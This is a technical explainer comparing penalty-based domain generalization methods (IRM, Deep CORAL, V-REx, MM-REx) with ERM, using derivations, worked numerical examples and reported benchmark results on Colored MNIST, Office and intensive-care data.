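# Penalties on differences between training domains: V-REx, Deep CORAL, Fish and Fishr compared with tuned empirical risk minimization

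## Several training domains, plain ERM and the meanings of invariance

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on labelled data from several sources so that it also predicts well on data from a source not seen in training. Researchers call each source, such as a hospital, camera, country or drawing style, a domain or an environment. Blanchard and colleagues first posed the problem in 2011 for a medical task, automatically sorting cells in flow cytometry data. Most work since then has dealt with images (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*).

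One family of methods adds a term to the ordinary training loss that grows with some difference between the training domains. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, point out that most of these methods differ only in the statistic they match. CORAL matches the covariances of a network's internal features, V-REx the average losses, IGA and Fish the average gradients of the loss, and Fishr the variances of those gradients. The hope is that what the training domains share will also hold in a new one. The common baseline is ordinary training without the extra term, which Zhu and colleagues still describe as hard to beat on the standard benchmarks.

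### Domains, risks and shifts

A domain $e$ is a probability distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a model $f$ with weights $\theta$ on that domain is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

In classification, the loss $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the training examples from all domains and minimizes their average loss. With $m$ domains of equal size, this is the same as minimizing the average of the risks $R_1,\dots,R_m$. Group distributionally robust optimization instead minimizes the largest of these risks.

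In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, so it can fit its features to the target. In domain generalization, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) defines it, the learner has no data from the test domain, labelled or unlabelled. Researchers therefore estimate success by training on all domains but one and measuring accuracy on the one left out.

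The distribution in each domain factors as $P_e(X,Y) = P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)$, and either factor can change between domains. Under covariate shift, $P_e(X)$ changes: one hospital sees older patients than another, but a given scan indicates the same disease in both. Under concept shift, $P_e(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input can have different labels. Zhu and colleagues give the example of annotators who disagree on whether a sentence is offensive, and prove that when the best classifier varies substantially in this way, a predictor that ignores the domain is suboptimal. The penalties in this family need a milder situation, in which some part of the input keeps a stable relation to the label. Benchmark studies also distinguish diversity shift, where new kinds of input appear at test time, such as drawings when the training data were photographs, from correlation shift, where the relation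 between features and label changes.

A feature is spurious if its relation to the label varies between domains. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a skin-lesion classifier that treated rulers in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training set more often had a ruler beside them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. Pasture predicts "cow" well in both, so a model trained with ERM relies on it and fails on a cow at the beach. The difference between 80% and 90% is the evidence that pasture is unreliable, and shuffling the two sets together removes that evidence.

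The same paper has a small regression example that can be solved exactly. An input $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label is $Y = X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a second input is $X_2 = Y$ plus noise of variance 1. $X_1$ is therefore a cause of the label and $X_2$ an effect of it. A least-squares fit on both inputs gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$ in one training domain and 20 in the other, the coefficient on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, and pooling equal amounts of data gives 0.94. ERM thus relies almost entirely on $X_2$. If a new domain sets $X_2$ to a constant, ERM's error grows without bound as that constant grows. A fit on $X_1$ alone has the coefficient 1 in every domain, and its error does not depend on $X_2$.

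### Average risk plus a weighted penalty

All the methods in this family share one template:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta)$$

The penalty $D$ is zero when the chosen statistic is equal in all training domains and grows as the statistic differs more between them. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the template is ERM.

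A large penalty weight $\lambda$ worsens the fit. Suppose the penalty $D$ is the squared difference between two risks, and one model has risks of 0.20 and 0.40 while another has 0.38 in both domains. The uneven model has the lower average risk, 0.30 against 0.38, but its penalty is 0.04 and the even model's is zero. Above $\lambda = 2$ the even model has the lower objective, although its risk is almost twice as high on the easier domain and only 0.02 lower on the harder one. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, fit no longer matters, and useless solutions with zero penalty become as good as any other. For a penalty on feature differences, one such solution is a feature extractor that maps every input to the same point. For a penalty on risk differences, one is a two-class model that always answers "50%", which has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2$ in every domain.

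The useful range of $\lambda$ lies between these extremes, but the learner has no data from the test domain to find it with. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and this difficulty affects every comparison with ERM.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

Papers on these methods use the word "invariant" for several conditions, which Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, find often contradict one another. Three of them matter most here. To see how they relate, split the network into a feature extractor $\Phi$, which is everything up to the last layer, and a head $w$, the linear classifier on top. For features with discrete values $z$, the risk is

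$$R_e = \sum_z P_e(\Phi = z)\sum_y P_e(Y=y\mid \Phi=z)\;\ell(w(z),y)$$

The domain affects the risk through the distribution of the features and the distribution of the label given the features. One can require either distribution, or the risk itself, to be equal across domains. If both distributions are equal, so is the risk, for any head. No other implication among these conditions holds in general, as three small cases show.

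Two domains can have the same feature distribution even when their labels depend on the features differently. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0 in one domain and between 1 and 2 in the other. The label is 1 on the right half of the first interval and on the left half of the second. A feature extractor that adds 1 to the first domain's inputs and subtracts 1 from the second's maps both onto the interval from 0 to 1. The feature distributions are then identical, but the labels are opposite at every point, so the error rates of any classifier on the two domains sum to 1. Before the transformation, a simple rule (label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2) classified both domains perfectly.

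A predictor's risk can differ between domains even when the relation between feature and label is the same. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a feature takes the values −1, 0 and +1. In every domain, the two labels are equally likely when the feature is 0, and the label agrees with the feature's sign 65% of the time when the feature is −1 or +1. Only the frequency of zeros changes. If the feature is 0 in 13% of cases in one domain and 73% in another, the best predictor from this feature is the same in both. Its risk (half the mean squared error) is 0.461 in the first and 0.488 in the second, because the second has more zeros, where the feature gives no information about the label. A penalty on unequal risks would still penalize this predictor, although it has learned nothing spurious.

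Equal risk guarantees neither of the other two. Suppose a screening model outputs only "suspicious" or "clear". At one hospital it flags half the patients and misclassifies 10% of those it flags and 30% of those it clears. At another it flags a quarter of the patients and misclassifies 20% of each group. Its error rate is 20% at both hospitals, but the share of patients it flags differs, and so does the probability that a flag is correct.

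Differences in label proportions cause a further conflict. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the cases are positive in one domain and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model must call the same share of cases positive in both, so a model that is perfect on the first domain errs on at least 40% of cases in the second. Some methods therefore align the features separately for each class, making $P_e(\Phi \mid Y)$ equal across domains. But *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves that overall and class-by-class alignment cannot both hold when label proportions differ, and that even class-by-class alignment does not ensure equal risk.

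The right condition depends on how the data arise. Wang and Veitch assume that some hidden nuisance, such as the lighting in a clinic, affects the input and correlates with the label without causing it, and they show that only three families of causal structure fit this assumption. In their first example, the label causes the input, as when diabetic eye disease damages the blood vessels seen in a photograph of the retina. The distribution of the nuisance-free part of the input given the label is then stable. When the task is to predict a disease from medical tests that mix its causes and its effects, the distribution of the label given the nuisance-free part is stable. For product reviews, where a writer's cheerfulness affects the text and correlates with readers' votes on whether the review is helpful, the distribution of the nuisance-free part itself is stable. A practitioner who knows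 only which domain each example came from has to guess which of these situations applies.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), the 2019 proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, aims at a stable label relation. It seeks a feature extractor on top of which one and the same head has the lowest possible risk in every training domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, such a head exists exactly when the mean label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi]$, agrees between domains wherever their features overlap. Searching for it directly means solving one optimization inside another, so the paper has a practical version, IRMv1:

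$$\sum_e R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the entire network and $w$ is a dummy scale on its output, held at 1. The gradient is zero when scaling the output up or down would not lower the risk in that domain.

IRMv1's condition is weaker than IRM's, since a nonlinear change to the output might still lower the risk. Kamath and colleagues built a two-feature problem in which the stable feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time. The spurious feature disagrees with it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% at test. The test loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the solution that IRMv1 approaches as its weight grows. In that limit, IRMv1 relied on the spurious feature more than ERM did.

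### Colored MNIST

The standard small test for all these methods also comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. It starts from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Each image is labelled 0 if the digit is 0 to 4 and 1 if it is 5 to 9. A random 25% of these labels are then flipped, so shape alone can predict the final label with at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is also coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in one training domain, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test domain.

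A model that uses colour alone therefore averages 85% in training and scores 10% at test, while the best model that uses shape alone scores 75% everywhere. A method that ignores colour loses ten points of training accuracy, and the only evidence against colour in the training data is that its accuracy differs between domains, at 80% and 90%. In the original experiments, ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. A network that received grey images reached 73.0% at test, and IRMv1 reached 66.9%. The IRMv1 figure overstates the method's performance because, as Kamath and colleagues note, its inventors picked its hyperparameters using test-domain accuracy, which would not be available in a real application.

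Shape meets all three conditions in Colored MNIST, since its distribution, its relation to the label and the risk of a shape-only model are the same in every domain. Colour fails two, because its relation to the label changes and a colour-only model errs in 20% of cases in one training domain and 10% in the other. But close to half the digits are red in each domain, so comparing the distribution of colour alone would show no difference.

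## Matching feature covariances: CORAL, 2016

CORAL (correlation alignment) is several years older than V-REx, Fish and Fishr. It compares the distribution of a model's features across domains using only the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. CORAL began as a method for unsupervised domain adaptation, and other researchers later applied it to domain generalization.

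### Re-colouring the source features

The first version of CORAL changes the data rather than the training loss. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, start with labelled features from a source domain and unlabelled features from a target domain. They scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlations between features can still differ between the domains. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a target domain of Western films, where most people wear hats, so a "head" feature and a "hat" feature may be positively correlated.

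The method looks for a linear transformation $A$ of the source features that brings their covariance $C_S$ as close as possible to the target covariance $C_T$:

$$\min_A \;\|A^\top C_S A - C_T\|_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If both covariances have full rank, $A = C_S^{-1/2}C_T^{1/2}$ makes the difference zero. The first factor "whitens" the source features, which removes their correlations, and the second "re-colours" them with the target's correlations. Suppose two features have variance 1 in both domains and are uncorrelated in the source, but have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. Each source feature becomes 0.894 times itself plus 0.447 times the other, which keeps its variance at 1 and raises the correlation between the two to 0.8. A classifier can then be trained on the source labels using features that have the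 target's correlations.

The covariance matrices of real features often lack full rank, so $C_S^{-1/2}$ may not exist. Sun and colleagues derive a solution for that case, but in practice they add the identity matrix to both covariances, and the algorithm then takes four lines of MATLAB. They say the seemingly simpler approach of whitening both domains fails because the source and target features probably lie in different subspaces.

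They tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, which give twelve pairs of source and target. With hand-designed image features, accuracy averaged 46.7%, compared with 37.8% without adaptation. The largest gain, from 56.4% to 85.9%, came with a digital SLR camera as the source and a webcam as the target.

### The Deep CORAL loss

The linear method needs three separate steps: extract features, transform them, train a classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, replaced them with a term in the training loss of a neural network. For a layer with $d$ outputs, the term is

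$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

The network processes a batch of source images and a batch of target images with the same weights, and each batch supplies one covariance matrix:

$$C_S = \frac{1}{n_S-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}(x_i-\bar x_S)(x_i-\bar x_S)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of the layer for source image $i$, $\bar x_S$ is the batch mean and $n_S$ is the number of source images. Since the matrix has $d^2$ entries, the factor $1/d^2$ turns the sum of squared differences into an average. The remaining factor of 1/4 cancels in the gradient:

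$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CORAL}}}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,(C_S-C_T)(x_i-\bar x_S)$$

The gradient for a target example has the opposite sign and uses the target mean and batch size. If there is only one feature and it varies more in the source than in the target, gradient descent pulls source examples towards their mean and pushes target examples away from theirs. An example at its domain's mean does not move. Adding a constant to every feature in one domain changes neither the loss nor its gradient, because covariances do not depend on the mean.

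The CORAL loss has to be combined with a classification loss, because a network can bring it to zero by mapping every image to the same point. A network can also lower the loss by shrinking its features, since halving all of them divides the loss by 16. Sun and Saenko therefore minimize the classification loss on the source images plus $\lambda$ times the CORAL loss, with one CORAL term for each layer they apply it to. They set $\lambda$ so that the two losses are about equal at the end of training, which requires no target labels. In one of their runs with $\lambda = 0$, fine-tuning on the source images increased the distance between the covariances until it was at least 100 times as large as with the penalty.

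Other adaptation methods of the time compared different statistics, and most of them fit under maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD passes each example through a map $\varphi$, averages the results within each domain and measures the distance between the two averages. If $\varphi$ leaves the features as they are, MMD compares only their means, as an earlier method called deep domain confusion (DDC) does. If $\varphi$ also includes the products of all pairs of features, MMD compares second moments too. The kernel $k(x,y)=(1+x^\top y)^2$ has this effect, since it expands to $1 + 2x^\top y + (x^\top y)^2$, and it gives

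$$\text{MMD}^2 = 2\,\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2 + \|M_S - M_T\|_F^2, \qquad M = C + \mu\mu^\top$$

where $\mu$ is the mean feature vector of a domain. When both means are zero, this is the CORAL loss multiplied by $4d^2$. When they are not, MMD with this kernel penalizes a difference in means and CORAL does not.

### Results with unlabelled target images

Sun and Saenko tested the loss on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, DSLR photographs and webcam images. Each ordered pair of domains is a shift, for six in total. They started from a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image network, already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and applied the loss to its last layer. They trained on all source images with labels and all target images without labels. The table gives target accuracy in percent. DAN (deep adaptation network) uses MMD with several kernels.

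| Shift | No adaptation | DDC | DAN | Deep CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → DSLR | 63.8 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| Amazon → webcam | 61.6 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 51.1 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| DSLR → webcam | 95.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 49.8 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Average | 70.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 72.1 |

Deep CORAL's average gain over no adaptation is two points. Most of it comes from the two shifts that start at Amazon (3.0 and 4.8 points). Between the SLR camera and the webcam, where the network was already at least 95% accurate, the gain is 0.3 points or less. The advantage over DAN is 0.8 points, while the standard deviations for single shifts run from 0.1 to 0.6.

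Later methods have outperformed Deep CORAL on this dataset. In *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran Deep CORAL with ResNet-50, a larger network, and it averaged 79.9%. They list 76.1% for the same network without adaptation. Their rerun of DAN reached 83.9%, and a method from around 2022 built on a vision transformer reached 91.6%, though part of that lead comes from the stronger network.

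Deep CORAL is still used to adapt models from labelled simulated data to unlabelled real data. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained networks on 1.4 million simulated gamma-ray spectra to recognize 32 radioactive isotopes, then adapted them to unlabelled measurements from a real detector. With a convolutional network, Deep CORAL raised accuracy on the real spectra from 80.0% to 93.7%, the best result of seven adaptation methods. It also helped with three transformer networks, but DAN and an adversarial method did better. In another test, where both domains were simulated and each spectrum could combine up to 14 isotopes, Deep CORAL lowered the scores of three of the five networks.

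### From one known target to several training domains

In domain generalization there is no target covariance to match, so the linear method has nothing to re-colour towards. The deep version survives because its formula needs only two batches of features, and both can come from training domains. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) gives the penalty for $m$ training domains as an average over all pairs, which can be rewritten around the mean covariance $\bar C$:

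$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2 \;=\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|C_i-\bar C\|_F^2$$

The penalty is therefore twice the variance of the covariance matrices across domains. All domains now have labels, so the classification loss covers all of them.

The version that most comparisons use differs from the 2016 formula in another way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing domain generalization algorithms, and their CORAL matches the means of the features as well as the covariances. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, uses the same definition on the activations of the last layer. In a public implementation, *algorithms/deepCORAL.py source*, the penalty for a pair of domains is

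$$\frac{1}{d}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\frac{1}{d^2}\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2$$

This is close to MMD with the quadratic kernel. The code omits the factor of 1/4, so a penalty weight of 1 acts on the covariances as strongly as a weight of 4 in the original formula. Weights from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The change of setting also removes the original reason for the penalty. In adaptation, training reduces the measured difference between the source and the domain where the model will be used. In domain generalization, training makes the known domains resemble one another, and the objective doesn't include the new one. Suppose the training images come from three cameras that differ in brightness. A penalty on feature differences may lead the network to ignore brightness, which helps with a fourth camera that is merely darker. If the fourth camera blurs its images, the network won't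 have been trained to ignore the blur.

### What the covariances leave out

CORAL takes no account of labels, so it can penalize a feature that predicts them perfectly. Take a feature equal to +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, in all domains. If a share $p$ of the examples is positive, the feature has mean $2p-1$ and variance $4p(1-p)$. In a domain with equal numbers of both classes the variance is 1, and in a domain with 90% positives it is 0.36. With this single feature, $d=1$ and the CORAL loss is

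$$\tfrac14\,(1-0.36)^2 = 0.1024$$

although the feature is exactly what the classifier should use. The version that also matches means gives a much larger value. The means are 0 and 0.8, so the penalty is $0.64 + 0.4096 = 1.0496$.

Suppose the penalty also matches feature means, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the average feature vectors of the positive and negative class, the same in every domain. The mean features of two domains with positive shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ then differ by $(p_1-p_2)(a_1-a_0)$. When the shares differ, the means match only if $a_1=a_0$, and then a linear head cannot separate the classes perfectly. In domain generalization, a practitioner could avoid this conflict by drawing batches with the same class proportions from every domain, since all training examples have labels, but in adaptation the target labels are missing.

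The penalty can also miss a change in how a feature relates to the label, even when class proportions are the same across domains. In Colored MNIST, colour coded as +1 and −1 has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 in both training domains, so the penalty is almost zero although colour's relation to the label differs between them.

Aligning the whole feature distribution would not guarantee a low error in the target domain either. In the standard bound, given in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (Zhang, 2021), the target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two feature distributions, plus $\beta$, the lowest combined error of any single classifier on the two domains. The survey treats $\beta$ as small enough to ignore, but alignment can increase it. In the two-interval example of Zhao and colleagues, alignment reduces the distance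 to zero but raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1.

The importance of these failures with real data is harder to establish. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict three outcomes, using three of four intensive-care data sources for training and the fourth for testing. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

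For acute kidney injury, which affected 18.6% to 41.7% of stays depending on the source, CORAL did worse than ERM on one test source (AUROC 0.723 against 0.804) and better on another (0.713 against 0.683). For sepsis, with rates of 4.2% to 6.6%, CORAL stayed within 0.004 of ERM on all four sources. These two outcomes fit the class-proportion argument. Mortality does not, because CORAL came within 0.006 of ERM on every source even though death rates ranged from 5.5% to 15.8%. A small penalty weight would also produce such close agreement, since it makes CORAL nearly identical to ERM.

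## Equalizing risks: REx and V-REx, 2020

CORAL ignores the labels, so it misses the spurious colour in Colored MNIST. A penalty on unequal risks does use them, and it counts against a colour-only model because the model's error rates differ between the two training domains (20% and 10%). David Krueger and colleagues proposed such a penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their principle, risk extrapolation (REx), is to make the training risks both low and similar.

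### From the worst mixture to the variance of the risks

REx extends group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use group DRO to minimize the worst training loss over a set of predefined groups. With domains as groups, the objective is

$$\max_{q_e\ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(\theta) \;=\; \max_e R_e(\theta)$$

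The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest entry. The left side shows that the method protects against any mixture of the training domains. In every mixture of the Colored MNIST training domains, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of cases, far from the 10% in the test domain. Group DRO even selects a colour-only model over a shape-only model here, because the worst training error is 20% for the first and 25% for the second.

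Minimax REx (MM-REx) keeps the maximization but lets the weights go below zero, down to a bound $\lambda_{\min}$:

$$\max_{q_e\ge \lambda_{\min},\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e \;=\; (1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e$$

The maximum is reached when every domain except the worst one has the smallest weight allowed. The worst domain then receives the rest, $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$, and rearranging gives the right side. Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ recovers group DRO, and $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ gives the average risk. With two risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the weights are −1 and 2 and the objective is 0.6, which is the risk the model would have if the change from the first domain to the second happened once more.

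This reading works because a risk is linear in the probabilities $P_e(x,y)$, so a weighted combination of risks equals the risk on the same weighted combination of distributions. Krueger and colleagues picture the risk as a flat surface over the space of distributions, the "risk plane", which passes through the training domains. In Colored MNIST the domains differ only in the share of images whose colour agrees with the label, so the plane is a line. This share is 80% and 90% in the training domains and 10% at test. Since $0.1 = 8(0.8)-7(0.9)$, the test risk of any model is $8R_1-7R_2$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the risks in the 80% and 90% domains. A colour-only model has a test error of $8(20\%)-7(10\%)=90\%$. If a model has equal training risks, its line is horizontal and its test risk equals its training risk. Real shifts rarely fit this picture so well. If the training domains are photographs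 and cartoons, a domain of sketches isn't a weighted combination of them.

MM-REx may also take its worst case over distributions that no data could have. With $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, the maximum covers the Colored MNIST test domain but also the extrapolation in the opposite direction, where colour would agree with the label in 160% of cases and disagree in −60%. Probabilities on that side become negative once $\lambda_{\min}$ falls below −1. Negative weights can make the objective non-convex even when each domain's risk is convex.

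Krueger and colleagues found a second version, variance REx (V-REx), simpler and more stable, and it also worked better in their experiments:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m (R_e-\bar R)^2=\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^m(R_i-R_j)^2$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean risk. Dividing the V-REx objective by $m$ gives the usual form, average risk plus penalty, with $\lambda=\beta/m$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only models with equal risks across domains keep a finite objective. MM-REx has the same limit as $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity. With two domains, twice the MM-REx objective equals $R_1+R_2+(1-2\lambda_{\min})|R_1-R_2|$, so the methods differ only in that MM-REx penalizes the absolute difference in risk and V-REx penalizes the squared difference.

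### How V-REx reweights the domains

The gradient of the V-REx objective is a weighted sum of the domain gradients:

$$\sum_{e=1}^m\Big[1+\frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e-\bar R)\Big]\nabla R_e$$

Suppose again that two domains have risks of 0.2 and 0.4, and let $\beta=20$. The mean is 0.3, so the easy domain has weight $1+20(-0.1)=-1$ and the hard one has weight $1+20(0.1)=3$. The easy domain's weight is negative whenever $\beta$ exceeds 10. A training step then raises the loss on the easy domain wherever that doesn't conflict with lowering it on the hard one. The weights move toward 1 as the risks approach each other. At risks of 0.29 and 0.31, they are 0.8 and 1.2. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-1$ has weights of −1 and 2 however small the gap is, and the weights swap when the order of the risks reverses. Krueger and colleagues think V-REx's smoother gradients may explain why it did better.

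Colored MNIST shows why someone would want to raise the error in an easy domain. Switching from colour to shape raises the error from 10% to 25% in one training domain and from 20% to 25% in the other, so any method that requires low training risk will use colour instead. But the same reweighting is harmful when a domain is hard for a reason the model can't fix. If one hospital's scans are blurred, V-REx can equalize the risks by making predictions for the other hospitals worse.

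V-REx and IRM also differ when only the distribution of inputs changes between domains. Every predictor then has the same relation to the label everywhere, so exact IRM does not favor one over another if the model class contains the best predictor. V-REx still penalizes differences in risk. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must choose between two answers with different losses. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 3, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and the model can't tell patients apart, so it can only choose how often to raise an alarm. If 10% and 20% of patients have the disease in the two training domains, neither ERM nor group DRO ever raises one. Their risks are 0.3 and 0.6 in training, but 2.7 in a domain where 90% have the disease. The only choice with equal risks is to raise an alarm 75% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.75 in every domain. That is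 the lowest possible worst-case risk over all disease rates, but in both training domains it is higher than the risk of never raising an alarm.

### Two theorems on finding the causes of the label

Krueger and colleagues prove two results about the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal across domains. Both use a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention changes one or more of these equations, for example by setting a variable to a constant. The domains are interventions on the inputs, which include every direct cause of the label, and the label's equation (its mechanism) stays the same in all domains.

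Theorem 1 covers linear equations with normally distributed noise and squared error. If the domains include three interventions on each input variable, each setting it to a different constant, then any linear predictor that satisfies REx has the true coefficients of the label's mechanism.

The proof looks at the errors in the coefficients. Let $\alpha_i$ be the true coefficient of $X_i$ minus the learned one, so that the prediction error is $\sum_i\alpha_iX_i+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the label's noise. Suppose some $\alpha_i$ are not zero, and let $X_j$ be the last of these variables in causal order. Setting $X_j$ to a constant $x$ doesn't affect the others, because none of them is an effect of $X_j$. With $S$ for the rest of the error, the risk is

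$$\mathbb E[(\alpha_jx+S)^2]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\,\mathbb E[S]\,x+\mathbb E[S^2]$$

This is a quadratic in $x$, and a quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points. Three different constants therefore cannot all give the same risk unless $\alpha_j=0$, which contradicts the assumption.

This theorem requires more domains when there are more input variables. With ten, it requires thirty interventions. Colored MNIST has two training domains, and its inputs are pixels rather than causal variables. The theorem shows that equal risks can be enough to identify a mechanism, but it gives no guarantee for image classifiers.

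Theorem 2 drops the assumption of linearity and instead requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. It also requires a loss, such as cross-entropy, whose expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities. Under these conditions, the predictor must give the label's true probabilities for every input. A predictor that gave different probabilities at an input $x$ would have a higher risk than the mechanism in the domain where an intervention sets every example's input to $x$. The theorem needs infinitely many domains, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight into how REx relates to causality.

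Both theorems assume that the mechanism has the same risk in every domain, because requiring exactly equal risks would otherwise exclude it. In Theorem 1, this follows from additive noise that doesn't change between domains. For the general case, Krueger and colleagues assume that the lowest achievable loss is the same for every input, a condition they call homoskedasticity. The three-valued feature of Kamath and colleagues violates this condition because the label is harder to predict when the feature is 0. Even the best predictor's risk therefore changes with the share of zeros.

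### Label noise that differs between domains

The problem is worse when the noise in the label itself changes from one domain to another. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, let $Y=X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and let $X_2=Y$ plus noise of variance $\sigma_2^2$. A predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the squared-error risk

$$(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2$$

The true mechanism, $a=1$ and $b=0$, has risk $\sigma_Y^2$. If the label noise has variance 1 in one domain and 4 in the other, the mechanism's risks are 1 and 4, and its V-REx penalty is $2.25\beta$. Let $\sigma_2^2=1$ in both domains. A predictor's two risks then differ by $3(b-1)^2$, which is zero only at $b=1$. The best predictor with $b=1$ has $a=0$, so it relies entirely on $X_2$, an effect of the label, and its risk is 1 in both domains. ERM on the pooled data gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.71, so the penalty increases reliance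 on the unstable input.

If the label noise is constant and $\sigma_2^2$ changes instead, the risks differ in proportion to $b^2$. Equal risks then require $b=0$, and V-REx recovers the mechanism. The same penalty therefore helps or harms depending on which noise level varies. It harms in the regression example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM, because the label noise there has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

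Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on linear tasks from the IRM paper, measuring the mean squared error of the learned coefficients. In one task, the noise in the effects of the label varied between domains, and the error on the causal coefficients was 0.001 for both REx and IRM. In the matching task, where the label noise varied instead, the error on the non-causal coefficients was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. IRM did better because it requires only that the mean label given the causes stay the same across domains, and changing the amount of noise does not change that mean. Krueger and colleagues also tried subtracting the variance of the labels from each domain's risk, as a baseline for how hard the domain is. This did not fix the problem and worsened results on tasks where plain REx had worked.

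### Colored MNIST and the other original experiments

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the hyperparameters Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen for IRM and replaced only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent. Krueger and colleagues call group DRO "risk interpolation".

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
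| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The three invariance penalties score about 45 points or more above the other two methods, and the differences among the three are within the noise. Their test accuracies are too optimistic because, like the original IRM figure, they come from tuning on the test domain. The table shows that these penalties can remove reliance on colour when well tuned, but not that a practitioner without test data would find those settings.

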